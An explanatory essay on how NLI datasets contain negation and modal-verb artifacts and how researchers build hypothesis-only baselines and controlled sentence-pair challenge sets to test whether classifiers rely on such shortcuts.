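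Poliak and colleagues ran a neural version of the baseline on ten NLI datasets, and it beat always guessing the most common label on six. The gains were largest for SNLI and MultiNLI, the two datasets for which people wrote hypotheses to fit a requested label. Results were mixed on the datasets where people only judged existing sentences. On one of these, MPE, the baseline did no better than guessing the most common label, and no frequent word strongly predicted a label. This fits the idea that asking people to write false sentences leads them to add "not", though the datasets differ in too many other ways to be sure.

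A high score can have causes other than keywords. In a dataset called FN+, Poliak and colleagues found few give-away words, but their baseline still did well on the pairs that weren't entailments. Many of those hypotheses were ungrammatical because a program had swapped in a wrong word, and the baseline had apparently learned to detect these errors. Length is a clue in SNLI, where Gururangan and colleagues found that half of the hypotheses with at least 12 words or punctuation marks are neutral. Some of the score may not reflect a flaw, since another of the ten datasets has hypotheses such as "Experts were sentient", which anyone can judge correctly without a premise.

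To see how much of the baseline's score comes from keywords, a tester can delete the negation words and modal verbs from all the hypotheses, retrain the baseline and compare the scores. The deletions would make the labels of ordinary pairs wrong, but that doesn't matter here because the test only measures how much the words help the baseline guess the label. The drop in score will underestimate this if other words in the same sentences also predict the label.

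### What a low score can hide

Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, show that a dataset can pass the hypothesis-only test and still contain a trivial shortcut. They planted code words in the data. For instance, one code word in the premise paired with a particular one in the hypothesis always meant entailment, but each code word alone occurred with all three labels. A hypothesis-only classifier can't find this pattern, but one that sees both sentences can easily exploit it. They also looked for natural patterns of this kind in SNLI by giving a hypothesis-only model a single word from the premise.

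Negation in the hypothesis could easily predict the label only in combination with negation in the premise. In an invented dataset, 300 hypotheses contain "not", and so do half of their premises. Of the 150 pairs in which only the hypothesis is negated, 80 are contradictions, compared with 20 of the 150 in which both sentences are negated. Overall, 100 of the 300 pairs are contradictions, exactly one third, so neither the word count nor the hypothesis-only baseline would reveal this pattern. Yet a classifier that answers contradiction whenever only the hypothesis contains "not" would be right on 53% of those pairs, regardless of what the sentences are about.

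The remedy is to count pairs in four groups: negation in neither sentence, in the premise only, in the hypothesis only and in both. A similar table for modal verbs could have the premise's verb in the rows and the hypothesis's verb in the columns. Many cells would contain few pairs, particularly the cell for "may" in the premise and "must" in the hypothesis, so the threshold for small n would matter.

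Even these finer counts can't separate the effect of the meaning of "not" from the effect of workers' habits, and the sampling model attributes the whole skew to rejection by workers. Fitting 1 / (3 − 2r) to MultiNLI's 48% would give an r of about 0.46, but that doesn't show that workers rejected 46% of their other ideas.

### When language models write the data

Many developers now have language models write training examples, which is cheaper than hiring people. In *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference*, Proebsting and Poliak (2024) tested whether this removes the artifacts. They gave GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B the instructions that SNLI's workers had received, including the example with the two dogs, and collected hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training premises.

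The problem got worse when language models wrote the hypotheses. A hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 72% on SNLI's hypotheses, 86% on Mistral's, 91% on Llama's and 96% on GPT-4's. The scores rose because the models' hypotheses were repetitive. GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" in more than 10,000 contradictions, over a fifth of those it wrote. A baseline trained on the SNLI workers' hypotheses scored higher on GPT-4's (88%) than on the workers' own, so GPT-4's hypotheses seem to follow many of the same patterns more consistently. Wrong labels don't explain the higher scores, since Proebsting and Poliak checked 300 pairs from each source by hand and agreed with 94% of GPT-4's labels, slightly more than for SNLI.

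*Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (Proebsting and Poliak, 2025), a longer version of the study, lists the most frequent give-away words for each source. In Mistral's data, "may" occurs 3,815 times and "could" 1,311 times, and both go with neutral 98% of the time. "Not" occurs 8,068 times and goes with contradiction 94% of the time. The instructions ask for a caption that "might be" true, and Mistral apparently often met that request by putting "may" in the sentence. A classifier trained on this data would likely learn that "may" means neutral, a rule that was only hypothetical in our discussion of MultiNLI.

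Neither "not" nor any modal verb is among the ten most frequent give-away words in the GPT-4 or Llama data, so the skew isn't universal. All three models date from 2023, and newer ones may write more varied sentences. But the Mistral result is a good reason to count modal verbs in any dataset that a language model helped to write.

Careful review seems to reduce spurious correlations. For WANLI, Liu and colleagues had GPT-3 imitate MultiNLI examples that a trained classifier had found ambiguous, then filtered the output and had two people judge each remaining pair. They report fewer of the known spurious correlations than in MultiNLI. One likely reason is that people chose the final label by reading the finished pair, rather than keeping the label the writer intended. The finding doesn't rule out undocumented correlations.

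*SEA-NLI* (2026), a more recent dataset about Southeast Asian culture, also includes a hypothesis-only check. Two large language models had F1 scores between 77% and 88% with both sentences, and between 21% and 29% with the hypothesis alone. F1 combines how many of a label's pairs a model finds with how often it is right when it gives that label. The paper compares these scores with a chance level of 33.3% and concludes that the data is robust against simple artifacts.

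That may be true, but the check is weaker evidence than it seems. If the models weren't trained on the dataset's hypotheses, they had no chance to learn which words in them predict the label. A model could also get a low F1 by answering neutral every time, which is sensible when it has no premise. Its average F1 on balanced data would be only about 17%. Training a small classifier on the hypotheses would be a better test.

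### Checking the trained classifier

To find out whether classifiers had learned the artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues split each test set into "easy" pairs, which their hypothesis-only model had labelled correctly, and "hard" pairs, which it had got wrong. They then trained three of the best NLI models of the time in the normal way, with both sentences, and scored them on each subset.

| Model | SNLI, all | SNLI, easy | SNLI, hard | MultiNLI matched, all | MultiNLI matched, easy | MultiNLI matched, hard |
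|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention Model | 84.7% | 92.4% | 69.4% | 72.0% | 85.3% | 55.8% |
| Enhanced Sequential Inference Model | 85.8% | 92.6% | 71.3% | 74.1% | 86.2% | 59.3% |
| Densely Interactive Inference Network | 86.5% | 93.4% | 72.7% | 77.0% | 87.6% | 64.1% |

On the mismatched genres, the best model scored 86.8% on easy pairs and 64.4% on hard ones. Gururangan and colleagues concluded that the models relied heavily on artifacts, and gaps of 20 to 30 points do suggest that. Still, the hard pairs are those the hypothesis-only baseline misclassified, and the models got well over half of them right, so they must have used some information from the premise. Some of the gap may also come from doubtful official labels, since pairs with such labels are probably more likely to end up in the hard subset.

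The split can create the opposite artifact in the hard subset. If the baseline usually predicts contradiction for hypotheses with "no", most contradictions with "no" are classed as easy, and the hard pairs with "no" are mainly entailment and neutral. The hard subset is therefore not a fair overall test, but it is useful for finding classifiers that rely too heavily on "no". A tester can measure how often a classifier wrongly predicts contradiction on hard pairs with a negated hypothesis.

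Gardner and colleagues tested trained classifiers more directly, by giving them single words. For each label, they chose the 50 words with the highest z and the 50 with the lowest. They ran the classifier on each word twice, once as the premise with an empty hypothesis and once as the hypothesis with an empty premise, and averaged the label's probability. For a transformer trained on SNLI, the average probability of contradiction was 12.5 percentage points higher for the high-z words than for the low-z words. The difference was 14.7 points for entailment and 7.9 for neutral. On RTE, a dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference for entailment was only 2.2 points.

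The classifier had evidently learned something about individual words. Gardner and colleagues warn that one-word inputs are very unnatural, so it is harder to say how much this affects the classifier's handling of real sentences. The figures are also averages over 50 words, so they don't show the effect of "not" or "never" alone. A tester can run the same probe on single keywords, including "must" and "may", and investigate further if the difference is large.

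Researchers disagree somewhat about how much can be inferred about the full classifier from a high hypothesis-only score. Román Jaimes argues that his baseline's 61.6% accuracy should be the starting point for SNLI, and that accuracy up to that level probably comes from spurious correlations. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, consider this kind of inference too hasty. A model trained without the premise has to rely on artifacts, but the same model trained on both sentences might learn to do the task properly and still get those pairs right.

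They tested this on SNLI pairs that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-based model had labelled correctly. For 300 of these pairs, they kept the hypothesis and rewrote the premise by hand so that the correct label changed. One hypothesis was "A little girl is riding her ox in a desert". The original premise described the girl walking an ox in a green field, and the new one described her riding it through the Sahara, which changed the label from contradiction to entailment. A classifier that uses only the hypothesis would give the same answer as before and be wrong every time.

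RoBERTa, trained on ordinary SNLI data, correctly labeled 76% to 90% of the edited pairs for five of the six label changes, but only 42% for the change from neutral to entailment. A word-based model that saw both sentences got 16% overall, so obvious clues in the new premises don't explain RoBERTa's accuracy. I think this is good evidence that a classifier trained on data full of artifacts can still use the premise most of the time. It also counts against treating the hypothesis-only score as the share of correct answers that come from shortcuts.

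For negation, the most relevant of these changes is from contradiction to entailment, where RoBERTa labelled 90% of 50 pairs correctly. Clues to contradiction in the hypothesis rarely stopped it from predicting entailment when the new premise supported the hypothesis. But in SNLI those clues include mentions of sleeping people, cats and deserts as well as "nobody" and "no", and Srikanth and Rudinger give no separate figure for negated hypotheses. A classifier could reach 90% overall and still fail on most of the few pairs that contain "not".

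## Building sentence pairs that test negation

To test how a classifier handles "not", a tester needs sentence pairs that differ from one another in negation and little else. These are controlled pairs, test items that differ in one chosen respect so that the tester can trace a change in the prediction to that difference. A challenge set contains items on which a suspected heuristic gives wrong answers. For negation, eight pairs are enough to tell several heuristics apart.

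### Eight pairs from two events

A negation test can start with a premise and a hypothesis about the same event, such as a mayor opening a bridge. This pair has four versions, with "not" in only the premise, only the hypothesis, both or neither. Four more pairs use the same combinations, but the hypothesis is about a different event, such as the mayor visiting a school. The correct label for the second four pairs is always neutral, because the mayor could have done both things, only one or neither.

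The last three columns show the predictions of three keyword rules. Each rule predicts contradiction (C) if "not" appears in the place named in its column heading, and entailment (E) otherwise. The rules never predict neutral (N).

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct | Hypothesis | Either sentence | Exactly one sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mayor opened the bridge. | The mayor opened the bridge. | E | E | E | E |
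| The mayor opened the bridge. | The mayor did not open the bridge. | C | C | C | C |
| The mayor did not open the bridge. | The mayor opened the bridge. | C | E | C | C |
| The mayor did not open the bridge. | The mayor did not open the bridge. | E | C | C | E |
| The mayor opened the bridge. | The mayor visited the school. | N | E | E | E |
| The mayor opened the bridge. | The mayor did not visit the school. | N | C | C | C |
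| The mayor did not open the bridge. | The mayor visited the school. | N | E | C | C |
| The mayor did not open the bridge. | The mayor did not visit the school. | N | C | C | E |
| **Correct answers** | | | 2 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 4 of 8 |

The "exactly one" rule gets all four same-event pairs right and all four different-event pairs wrong. In the formula of Doan and colleagues, r = m × p₁ × p₂, m represents whether the two sentences describe the same event. The rule multiplies the polarities, p₁ and p₂, but leaves out m. For same-event pairs, m is 1, so leaving it out makes no difference. These pairs therefore can't reveal that a classifier relies on the rule.

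The total score can also mislead. A classifier that recognizes events perfectly but ignores "not" would answer entailment four times and neutral four times, getting 6 of 8, which is better than any of the three rules. One that always answers neutral would get 4, the same as the "exactly one" rule. A tester has to look at which pairs a classifier gets wrong and repeat the design with many other events to check that the pattern isn't specific to mayors and bridges.

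*The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024) uses a similar four-way layout for language models that fill in a missing word. The first sentence says that someone likes or doesn't like an activity, and the second ends in a blank after "is happy to" or "isn't happy to". Repeating the activity in the blank makes no sense if exactly one of the sentences is negated. The sentences are otherwise fixed, so only negation can explain a change in how often the model repeats the activity.

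### Right answers for the wrong reason

McCoy and Linzen (2018), in *Non-entailed subsequences as a challenge for natural language inference*, found that classifiers used negation words in this way while looking for a different shortcut. They suspected that classifiers label a sentence as entailing any string of consecutive words inside it. That label is often correct, since "John likes Baltimore a lot" entails "John likes Baltimore". It is wrong for "They heard the tapes are of no importance" and "They heard the tapes", because people can hear that tapes are unimportant without hearing the tapes.

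McCoy and Linzen generated 200 pairs of this kind with the verbs "heard", "believed", "felt" and "claimed", using words and phrases from MultiNLI's training data so that the classifiers would have been trained on all of them. Three workers judged each pair. McCoy and Linzen kept the 88 pairs that two workers agreed made sense and were not entailments.

They tested five LSTM models. All five had classifiers trained on MultiNLI, but their sentence encoders were pretrained differently. Guessing between "entailment" and "not entailment" would give 50% accuracy on the 88 pairs.

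| Earlier training of the encoder | MultiNLI | The 88 pairs | The same pairs without negation words |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 75% | 8% | 1% |
| Grammatical tagging | 67% | 17% | 3% |
| Generating images from captions | 61% | 24% | 3% |
| Language modeling | 72% | 6% | 0% |
| None (random weights) | 73% | 3% | 1% |

Most of the pairs the models got right had a negation word in the premise but not in the hypothesis, as in the example with the tapes. McCoy and Linzen therefore deleted the negation words from all the pairs. Deleting a negation word often changes the correct label, but it doesn't in these pairs. For example, hearing that the tapes are of importance still doesn't entail hearing the tapes. A model that had rejected the entailment based on the sentence's meaning should have kept rejecting it, but the best score fell from 24% (about 21 pairs) to 3% (about 3 pairs).

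So nearly all the correct answers had depended on an irrelevant word. The "exactly one" rule would produce the same pattern, since it answers contradiction when only the premise is negated, and contradiction counts as "not entailment". A keyword shortcut can also make a weak model look better. The model with the highest score on the 88 pairs had the lowest score on MultiNLI, and its lead almost disappeared without the negation words.

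The set is small and the models are old, but newer models weren't necessarily better at the underlying problem. *Adversarial Analysis of Natural Language Inference Systems* (Chien and Kalita, 2019) tested transformers on the same sentence type in HANS, a later and larger challenge set. BERT and a related model, in two sizes each, correctly classified at most 4% of the pairs that weren't entailments.

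### Keeping the words and changing their order

Unrelated events are one way to break the link between a one-sided "not" and contradiction. Another is to keep every word and change who the sentence is about. Dasgupta, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing machine-learned representations*, did this with comparisons. For the premise "The woman is more cheerful than the man", they had two hypotheses:

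- "The woman is not more cheerful than the man." This is a contradiction.
- "The man is not more cheerful than the woman." This is an entailment.

Both hypotheses contain the same words, so a model that ignores word order must give them the same label and can't score above 50%. Dasgupta and colleagues generated 14,670 pairs of this type. They also generated as many pairs in which the sentences differed only in word order, and as many in which one sentence had "more" where the other had "less".

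Dasgupta and colleagues tested InferSent, a network that converts each sentence into a list of 4,096 numbers before comparing them. Trained on SNLI, it labelled 84.8% of SNLI's test pairs correctly but only 45.2% of the "not" pairs. A model that averaged the word vectors in each sentence got 49.0% of the "not" pairs right. InferSent mostly answered contradiction when the sentences differed in "not", almost always answered contradiction when they differed in "more" and "less", and almost always answered entailment when they had exactly the same words. They infer three heuristics from these answers, one of which is that a difference in negation means contradiction.

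They then checked whether that heuristic would be useful on SNLI. Of the SNLI pairs containing "no", "not" or "n't", 58% were contradictions and 20% were entailments. The two sentences in each of their test pairs share far more words than those in most SNLI pairs, so they repeated the count on the 10,000 SNLI pairs with the most overlap. Only 25% of these pairs were contradictions, compared with 60% of the ones containing negation. This suggests that the heuristic would be even more useful on high-overlap pairs, although their percentages imply that only about 50 of the 10,000 contained a negation word.

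The network could learn the correct pattern. When Dasgupta and colleagues trained InferSent from scratch on SNLI mixed with 40,000 comparison pairs of all three types, it got over 99% of new comparison pairs right and did as well on SNLI as before. When they instead further trained the finished classifier on comparisons alone, it did equally well on comparisons, but its accuracy on SNLI fell to 56%.

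### Adding a "not" that changes nothing

A quicker method is to add an irrelevant negation to existing test pairs. In *Stress Test Evaluation for Natural Language Inference*, Naik, Ravichander and colleagues (2018) appended "and false is not true" to every hypothesis in MultiNLI's development sets. The added clause is always true, so the correct label stays the same. The six models they tested lost about 23 percentage points of accuracy on average.

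It would be easy to read this as proof that the word "not" misled the models. But Naik and colleagues also ran a version with "and true is true", which has no negation. Averaged over the six models, the results on the matched genres were:

| Ending of the hypothesis | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Unchanged | 70.5% |
| "and true is true" | 53.3% |
| "and false is not true" | 47.2% |

About 17 of the 23 points are lost even with the harmless ending, so the negation accounts for at most 6 or so, and the word "false" or the extra length might explain some of those. The type of error is also evidence against the keyword heuristic. Naik and colleagues found no increase in entailment or neutral pairs mislabelled as contradictions. The additional errors were wrong neutral answers, which suggests that the added words mattered mainly because they made the two sentences less similar.

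Their better evidence for a keyword effect comes from reading errors by hand. Before building the stress tests, they examined 100 mistakes by one of the best models of the time on MultiNLI's matched genres, and attributed 13 to strong negation words that led it to answer "contradiction". In one, the premise was that enthusiasm for the Broadway production of *The Lion King* was dwindling, and the hypothesis was that the show "is no longer enthusiastically attended". The correct label was "entailment". The sample contains only errors, so it doesn't show how often such words led the model to the right answer.

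Anyone who uses this kind of test should include a version without negation and count how often the classifier gives each wrong label. Newer models do better on the whole collection of stress tests. Chien and Kalita report 77% for BERT-large, compared with 86% on MultiNLI. But the 77% is an average over all the stress tests, including those for spelling errors and antonyms, so it is weak evidence of how well the model handles negation.

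### Standard test sets rarely need the "not"

Negation is common in ordinary English. It appears in over 28% of sentences in books and 27% in conversations, but only about 9% in Wikipedia, according to counts by Hossain and colleagues (2020) cited in *Not all Negation Cues are Equal* (Tan and Blanco, 2026). Hossain and colleagues also studied how well NLI benchmarks cover negation. Two years later, a follow-up by Hossain and two co-authors, as summarized by She and colleagues, found that negation is underrepresented in language-understanding benchmarks and often doesn't affect the label when it does appear.

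Many MultiNLI pairs contain negation, so a lack of such pairs is probably a less important problem there than negation that doesn't affect the label. If the label would be the same without the negation word, a classifier can ignore the word and still be right. The standard score can therefore hide a classifier's failure to account for negation, as well as its use of the keyword shortcut.

In 2020, Hossain and colleagues therefore made new pairs from SNLI, MultiNLI and RTE examples by adding "not" to the main verb of the premise, the hypothesis or both. With the original pair, this gives the same four combinations as half of the eight-pair design, except that the sentences come from real datasets and their content doesn't always match. In *Not another Negation Benchmark* (2022), Truong, Cohn and colleagues tested a RoBERTa classifier trained on MultiNLI on the new MultiNLI pairs. Its F1 was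 0.68, compared with 0.86 on MultiNLI pairs that already contained negation. Some of the difference may come from awkward edited sentences, but the score on the ordinary pairs clearly overstated how well the classifier handles negation.

### When different events look like contradictions

A classifier can fail the different-event half of the eight-pair design even if it ignores "not". In *Simple but Challenging*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2022) built Simple Pair, a dataset made up only of neutral pairs of very simple sentences. Half of the hypotheses are affirmative and half negated. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, each in two sizes and trained on either SNLI or MultiNLI. None scored above 28.3% when the premise was a single short clause, although always answering neutral would have scored 100%.

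In most of their errors, the models wrongly predicted contradiction, especially when the two sentences had different subjects. For example, they judged that "The apple is expensive" contradicts "The banana is expensive". Neither sentence contains a negation, so a keyword rule about "not" cannot explain this error. Luo and colleagues attribute the errors to the training data's assumption that both sentences describe the same event, which may lead a classifier to treat any mismatch as a contradiction. Accuracy rose significantly when they changed the hypothesis to repeat the premise as well, as in "The apple is expensive and the orange is juicy".

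For this reason, the fifth row of the eight-pair table is as important as the rows with "not". A classifier gives evidence of a negation shortcut if it answers neutral in the fifth row but contradiction when "not" appears in one of the sentences. If it answers contradiction even for "The mayor opened the bridge" and "The mayor visited the school", its contradictions in the next two rows aren't evidence of the shortcut. It also helps to choose two events that could easily happen together. Apples and bananas can both be expensive, but a reader who assumes both sentences describe the same item will see a conflict.

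Simple Pair also includes premises that join two clauses, and no model got more than 35.4% of these right. Given "The apple is expensive and the orange is not sweet", BERT and RoBERTa tended to label "The apple is not sweet" as an entailment. They apparently connected "not" with "sweet" correctly but attached the result to the wrong fruit. The models made the same error without "not", labeling "The apple is sweet" as an entailment when the premise described only the orange as sweet. A tester who looked only at the negated version might have mistaken this for a problem with scope.

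Adding just 6,000 examples built from the same templates and split equally among the three labels raised the scores on Simple Pair to nearly 100%. The models usually also improved on longer pairs assembled from SNLI and MultiNLI sentences, but three of the smaller models got worse on randomly matched premises and hypotheses.

### Negation that reverses a word relation

The tests so far mostly check whether a classifier reacts to "not" when it shouldn't. *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment* (Geiger, Richardson and Potts, 2020) introduced MoNLI, which tests whether a classifier reacts when it should. Flowers are plants, so "The children are holding flowers" entails "The children are holding plants". As with the horse and the racehorse earlier, negation reverses the direction of entailment, so "The three children are not holding plants" entails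 "The three children are not holding flowers".

Geiger and colleagues took sentences from SNLI's training data and replaced one noun with a more general or more specific one. They paired each original sentence with its edited version in both directions, so half of the labels are entailment and half are neutral. The dataset has 1,476 pairs without a relevant negation and 1,202 in which "not" applies to the replaced noun. BERT trained on SNLI labeled 94.4% of the first group correctly and 2.2% of the second.

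The affirmative group is an essential control because classifiers can fail at word relations even without negation. Sanchez Carmona, Mitchell and Riedel (2018), in *Behavior Analysis of NLI Models*, swapped pairs of words such as "footbridge" and "bridge" between SNLI premises and hypotheses. One widely used model scored 89.8% before the swap but only 31.5% on the swapped pairs whose correct label had changed. BERT's 94.4% on the affirmative pairs shows that it could identify which nouns were more general, so its failure on the negated pairs has to do with "not".

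The 2.2% is also much too low for guessing. The "exactly one" rule would score 50%, because both sentences in every negated MoNLI pair contain "not" and the rule would label every pair entailment. BERT did far worse because it used the word relation in the wrong direction, as if "not" weren't there. Geiger and colleagues point out that only 38 SNLI pairs have negation in both sentences, so BERT had very few examples from which to learn the reversal. Adding MultiNLI, which has about 18,000 such pairs, hardly changed the results, but those pairs may not require the reversal either.

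This reversal can also cause errors in a homemade test. Suppose a tester changes "the bridge" to "a structure" in the hypothesis to avoid repeating the premise word for word. "The mayor opened the bridge" still entails "The mayor opened a structure", but "The mayor did not open the bridge" does not entail "The mayor did not open a structure", because the mayor could have opened another structure. A rewording is safe in all the same-event pairs only if it means the same as the original.

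### Negation that applies to something else

A classifier can label every MoNLI pair correctly by finding which noun is more general and reversing the answer if the sentence contains "not", without checking what "not" applies to. ScoNe, a dataset by She and colleagues, rules out this shortcut by turning each negated MoNLI pair into a set of six. The six versions have zero, one or two negations, and each negation may or may not affect the noun.

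The double negation is the most revealing case. "There is no way that the cowboy did not fall off a horse" means that he did fall off one, so the label is the same as without any negation. The table shows DeBERTa's accuracy after three kinds of training. The first column of scores is for training on MultiNLI and two other general datasets.

| Negations in each sentence | General NLI data | Plus MoNLI | Plus MoNLI and ScoNe |
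|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.0% | 96.2% | 100% |
| One, not affecting the noun | 86.0% | 87.5% | 100% |
| Two, neither affecting the noun | 81.5% | 99.5% | 100% |
| Two, both affecting the noun | 91.0% | 8.9% | 100% |
| One, affecting the noun | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |
| Two, one of them affecting the noun | 5.0% | 100% | 100% |

Training on MoNLI fixed the two conditions that DeBERTa had failed, but made it fail on double negation. RoBERTa followed the same pattern, falling from 96.5% to 4.5% on double negation. Both models had evidently learned more than "reverse if there is a 'not'", since they still did well when the negation didn't affect the noun. But they hadn't learned that a second negation can undo the first, because MoNLI contains no examples of this, so testing on MoNLI alone would have missed the failure.

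The pairs by Hossain and colleagues helped less. After training on them, DeBERTa scored 37% and 29% in the two conditions it had originally failed. Pairs made by adding "not" to main verbs apparently teach a classifier little about how negation changes the relation between general and specific nouns.

Truong and colleagues looked at negations that apply to only part of a clause. In "Not for the first time, she felt utterly betrayed", "not" applies only to the opening phrase, so the woman did feel betrayed. Their test suite, NaN-NLI, has 258 pairs based on 48 premises taken from a chapter on negation in an English grammar. They wrote about five hypotheses for each premise by moving, adding, deleting or replacing small words, so that each hypothesis stayed very similar to its premise.

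RoBERTa, trained on MultiNLI, had an F1 of 0.58 on NaN-NLI and 0.21 on its neutral pairs. It got every hypothesis right for 12 of the 48 premises, a strict standard because one mistake in five counts as a failure. Most of its errors were wrong predictions of entailment, which Truong and colleagues connect with the high word overlap. These errors therefore don't suggest that the classifier answers contradiction whenever it finds "not". The results do show that a good score on pairs with "did not" is weak evidence that a classifier can handle phrases like "not ten minutes ago".

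Even after further training on Hossain and colleagues' pairs, the classifier's error rate varied a lot between constructions. It made no errors when "not" applied to one half of a contrast, as in "not on Friday but on Saturday", but was wrong on 56% of the pairs in which "not" was attached to a quantity. For example, it wrongly inferred from "Not one, not two, but three of them made the mistake" that more than three did. Some of these errors may have more to do with numbers than with negation.

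### What a score after fine-tuning shows

Fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of a particular task, almost solves ScoNe. Tan and Blanco reported in September 2026 that RoBERTa-large, fine-tuned on ScoNe's training pairs, scored between 97.5% and 100% in each of the six conditions. A version given extra pre-training on negation before fine-tuning scored 100% in all six.

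After fine-tuning on SNLI instead of those training pairs, the ordinary RoBERTa-large scored 64.4% on ScoNe and 6.0% on the negated part of MoNLI. A classifier that knew all the word relations but ignored negation would get four of ScoNe's six conditions right, or 66.7%. So six years after Geiger and colleagues published their results, a larger transformer trained on SNLI still made mostly the same mistake.

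The near-perfect score after fine-tuning on ScoNe shows that the network can learn how these negations work and apply the pattern to nouns that were not in the fine-tuning pairs. It also suggests that the original failure came mainly from the training data, not from a limit of the network. The SNLI score is still the relevant one for somebody who downloads a classifier trained only on standard NLI data.

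A high score after fine-tuning may also depend on specific features of the examples. Naik and colleagues retrained one of their models with "and false is not true" added to training pairs, and its accuracy on that stress test rose from 51% to 69%, almost back to normal. When they changed the added clause to "green is not red", it scored 49%, so the model had learned to disregard one particular phrase. ScoNe's test is harder to pass this way because it uses new nouns, but its sentence patterns match those in training, and most of its negations are "not".

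Geiger and colleagues tried to address this problem by examining BERT's internal values after fine-tuning it on MoNLI, when it scored 90% on negated pairs with new nouns. They changed these values and checked whether BERT's answers changed as they would if it were looking up the word relation and then reversing it. The answers did change this way on large parts of the dataset. This is stronger evidence than accuracy alone, though the procedure they tested for is the one that doesn't account for scope.

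A high score on ScoNe also doesn't rule out the keyword rules in the eight-pair table. The premise and hypothesis in each ScoNe pair contain the same negations, and the only labels are entailment and neutral. A classifier could score 100% and still answer contradiction whenever just one sentence contains "not", because ScoNe has no such pairs. A tester checking for this shortcut also needs the eight pairs.

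NaN-NLI, which Truong and colleagues built only for testing, is still difficult. Tan and Blanco gave RoBERTa-large extra pre-training on negation and then trained it on MultiNLI, and it got all the hypotheses right for 13 of the 48 premises, compared with 12 for the smaller RoBERTa in 2022. Their list of 214 negation expressions also suggests how much the usual tests leave out. It includes "unable", "without" and "no longer", and 167 of the entries are words with a negative prefix or suffix. A tester can use any of these in the eight-pair design by replacing "did not open" with "was unable to open" or "no longer opens", as long as the affirmative sentence changes to match.

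## Building sentence pairs that test modal verbs

A tester can adapt the eight-pair negation design to modal verbs, but the correct labels are harder to determine because "must" and "may" each have several meanings and interact with negation. Semanticists also disagree about one of the most basic inferences from "must".

### What follows from "must" and "may"

Semanticists often explain modal verbs in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. *Intensional Anaphora* (2026) treats a modal verb as a relation between two sets of worlds, much as "some" and "every" relate two sets of things. In simplified form:

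might p = p is true in at least one accessible world

must p = p is true in every accessible world

The modal base determines which worlds are accessible. For epistemic modality, they are the worlds that fit what the speaker knows. For deontic modality, they are the worlds in which everybody obeys the rules, and "may" takes the place of "might". Several labels follow:

- "Must" entails "may", as long as at least one world is accessible. The reverse fails because p can be true in some accessible worlds and false in others.
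- An obligation doesn't entail that the act happens, since people in the real world don't always obey the rules.
- "Must not" means that p is false in every accessible world, and "need not" means only that it is false in at least one. "Must not" therefore entails "need not", but not the other way round.
- "Must" contradicts "need not", and "may" contradicts "must not".

The label for a pair containing "may not" depends on whether the phrase expresses a prohibition or a possibility. "Visitors may park here" contradicts "Visitors may not park here", but "It may rain" and "It may not rain" can both be true. A tester can avoid the ambiguity by writing "are not allowed to" for a prohibition and "might not" for a possibility.

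Semanticists disagree about whether epistemic "must p" entails p. The definition above implies that it does, because the real world always fits what the speaker knows. Yet "It must be raining" sounds less certain than "It is raining". Von Fintel and Gillies (2010) defended the entailment, arguing that "must" signals that the speaker inferred the conclusion indirectly, not that the speaker is less sure of it. They also pointed out that "It must be raining, but perhaps it isn't" sounds contradictory. Daniel Lassiter disagrees. As Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026) summarize his account in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, "must p" only requires the probability of p to be close to the maximum, so p could still be false. It's therefore best to leave out pairs like "Anna must have left" and "Anna left". "Anna must have left" can instead be paired with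 "Anna has probably left", which follows on both accounts.

Pairs with "or" are also risky. In *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ozeki, Ando and colleagues (2025) discuss two well-known puzzles. In standard deontic logic, "You must post the letter" entails "You must post the letter or burn it", which most people find odd. "You may eat an apple or a banana" seems to entail "You may eat an apple", but the logic doesn't support that inference.

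### Ten pairs about one gate

The pairs below use a building site's traffic rules. In a real test, every modal sentence would start with "Under the site rules", so that readers take "must" as an obligation and "may" as a permission. The two sentences in each pair differ only in the modal in the first six pairs and only in the content in the last four.

The last three columns show what three faulty classifiers would predict:

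- **Modal rule:** neutral if the hypothesis contains a modal verb, and entailment otherwise.
- **"Not" rule:** contradiction if the hypothesis contains "not", and entailment otherwise.
- **Modals ignored:** this classifier understands everything except modal verbs, so it treats "must use", "may use" and "uses" as the same.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Correct | Modal rule | "Not" rule | Modals ignored |
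|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena must use the north gate. | Lena may use the north gate. | E | N | E | E |
| Lena may use the north gate. | Lena must use the north gate. | N | N | E | E |
| Lena must use the north gate. | Lena uses the north gate. | N | E | E | E |
| Lena must use the north gate. | Lena need not use the north gate. | C | N | C | C |
| Lena need not use the north gate. | Lena must not use the north gate. | N | N | C | E |
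| Lena must not use the north gate. | Lena need not use the north gate. | E | N | C | E |
| Lena must use the north gate. | Lena must use a gate. | E | N | E | E |
| Lena must use the north gate. | Lena must stay away from the north gate. | C | N | E | C |
| Lena must use the north gate. | Lena must wear a helmet. | N | N | E | N |
| Lena may use the north gate. | Lena may stay away from the north gate. | N | N | E | C |
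| **Correct answers** | | | 4 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 6 of 10 |

The seventh to ninth pairs are the best test of the modal rule. They share a premise, and all three hypotheses contain "must", but each has a different correct label. A classifier that predicts neutral for all three is probably reacting to "must", though it may predict neutral too often in general. The "not" rule fails on the fifth and sixth pairs, whose hypotheses are negated but whose correct labels are neutral and entailment, respectively.

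A classifier that ignores modals gets the first pair right by luck but fails the second and the last. Two obligations contradict each other if nobody could fulfil both, as in the eighth pair, but a person can be allowed both to use a gate and to stay away from it.

The total is a poor guide here too, since always answering neutral would get 5 of 10, more than either keyword rule.

Some of these labels are strict. "Lena may use the north gate" suggests she has a choice, so some readers will hesitate to call it an entailment of "Lena must use the north gate". For the same reason, some will call the last pair an entailment. The standard in NLI is what a careful reader would infer, so several people should label the pairs before anyone counts a classifier's answers as errors.

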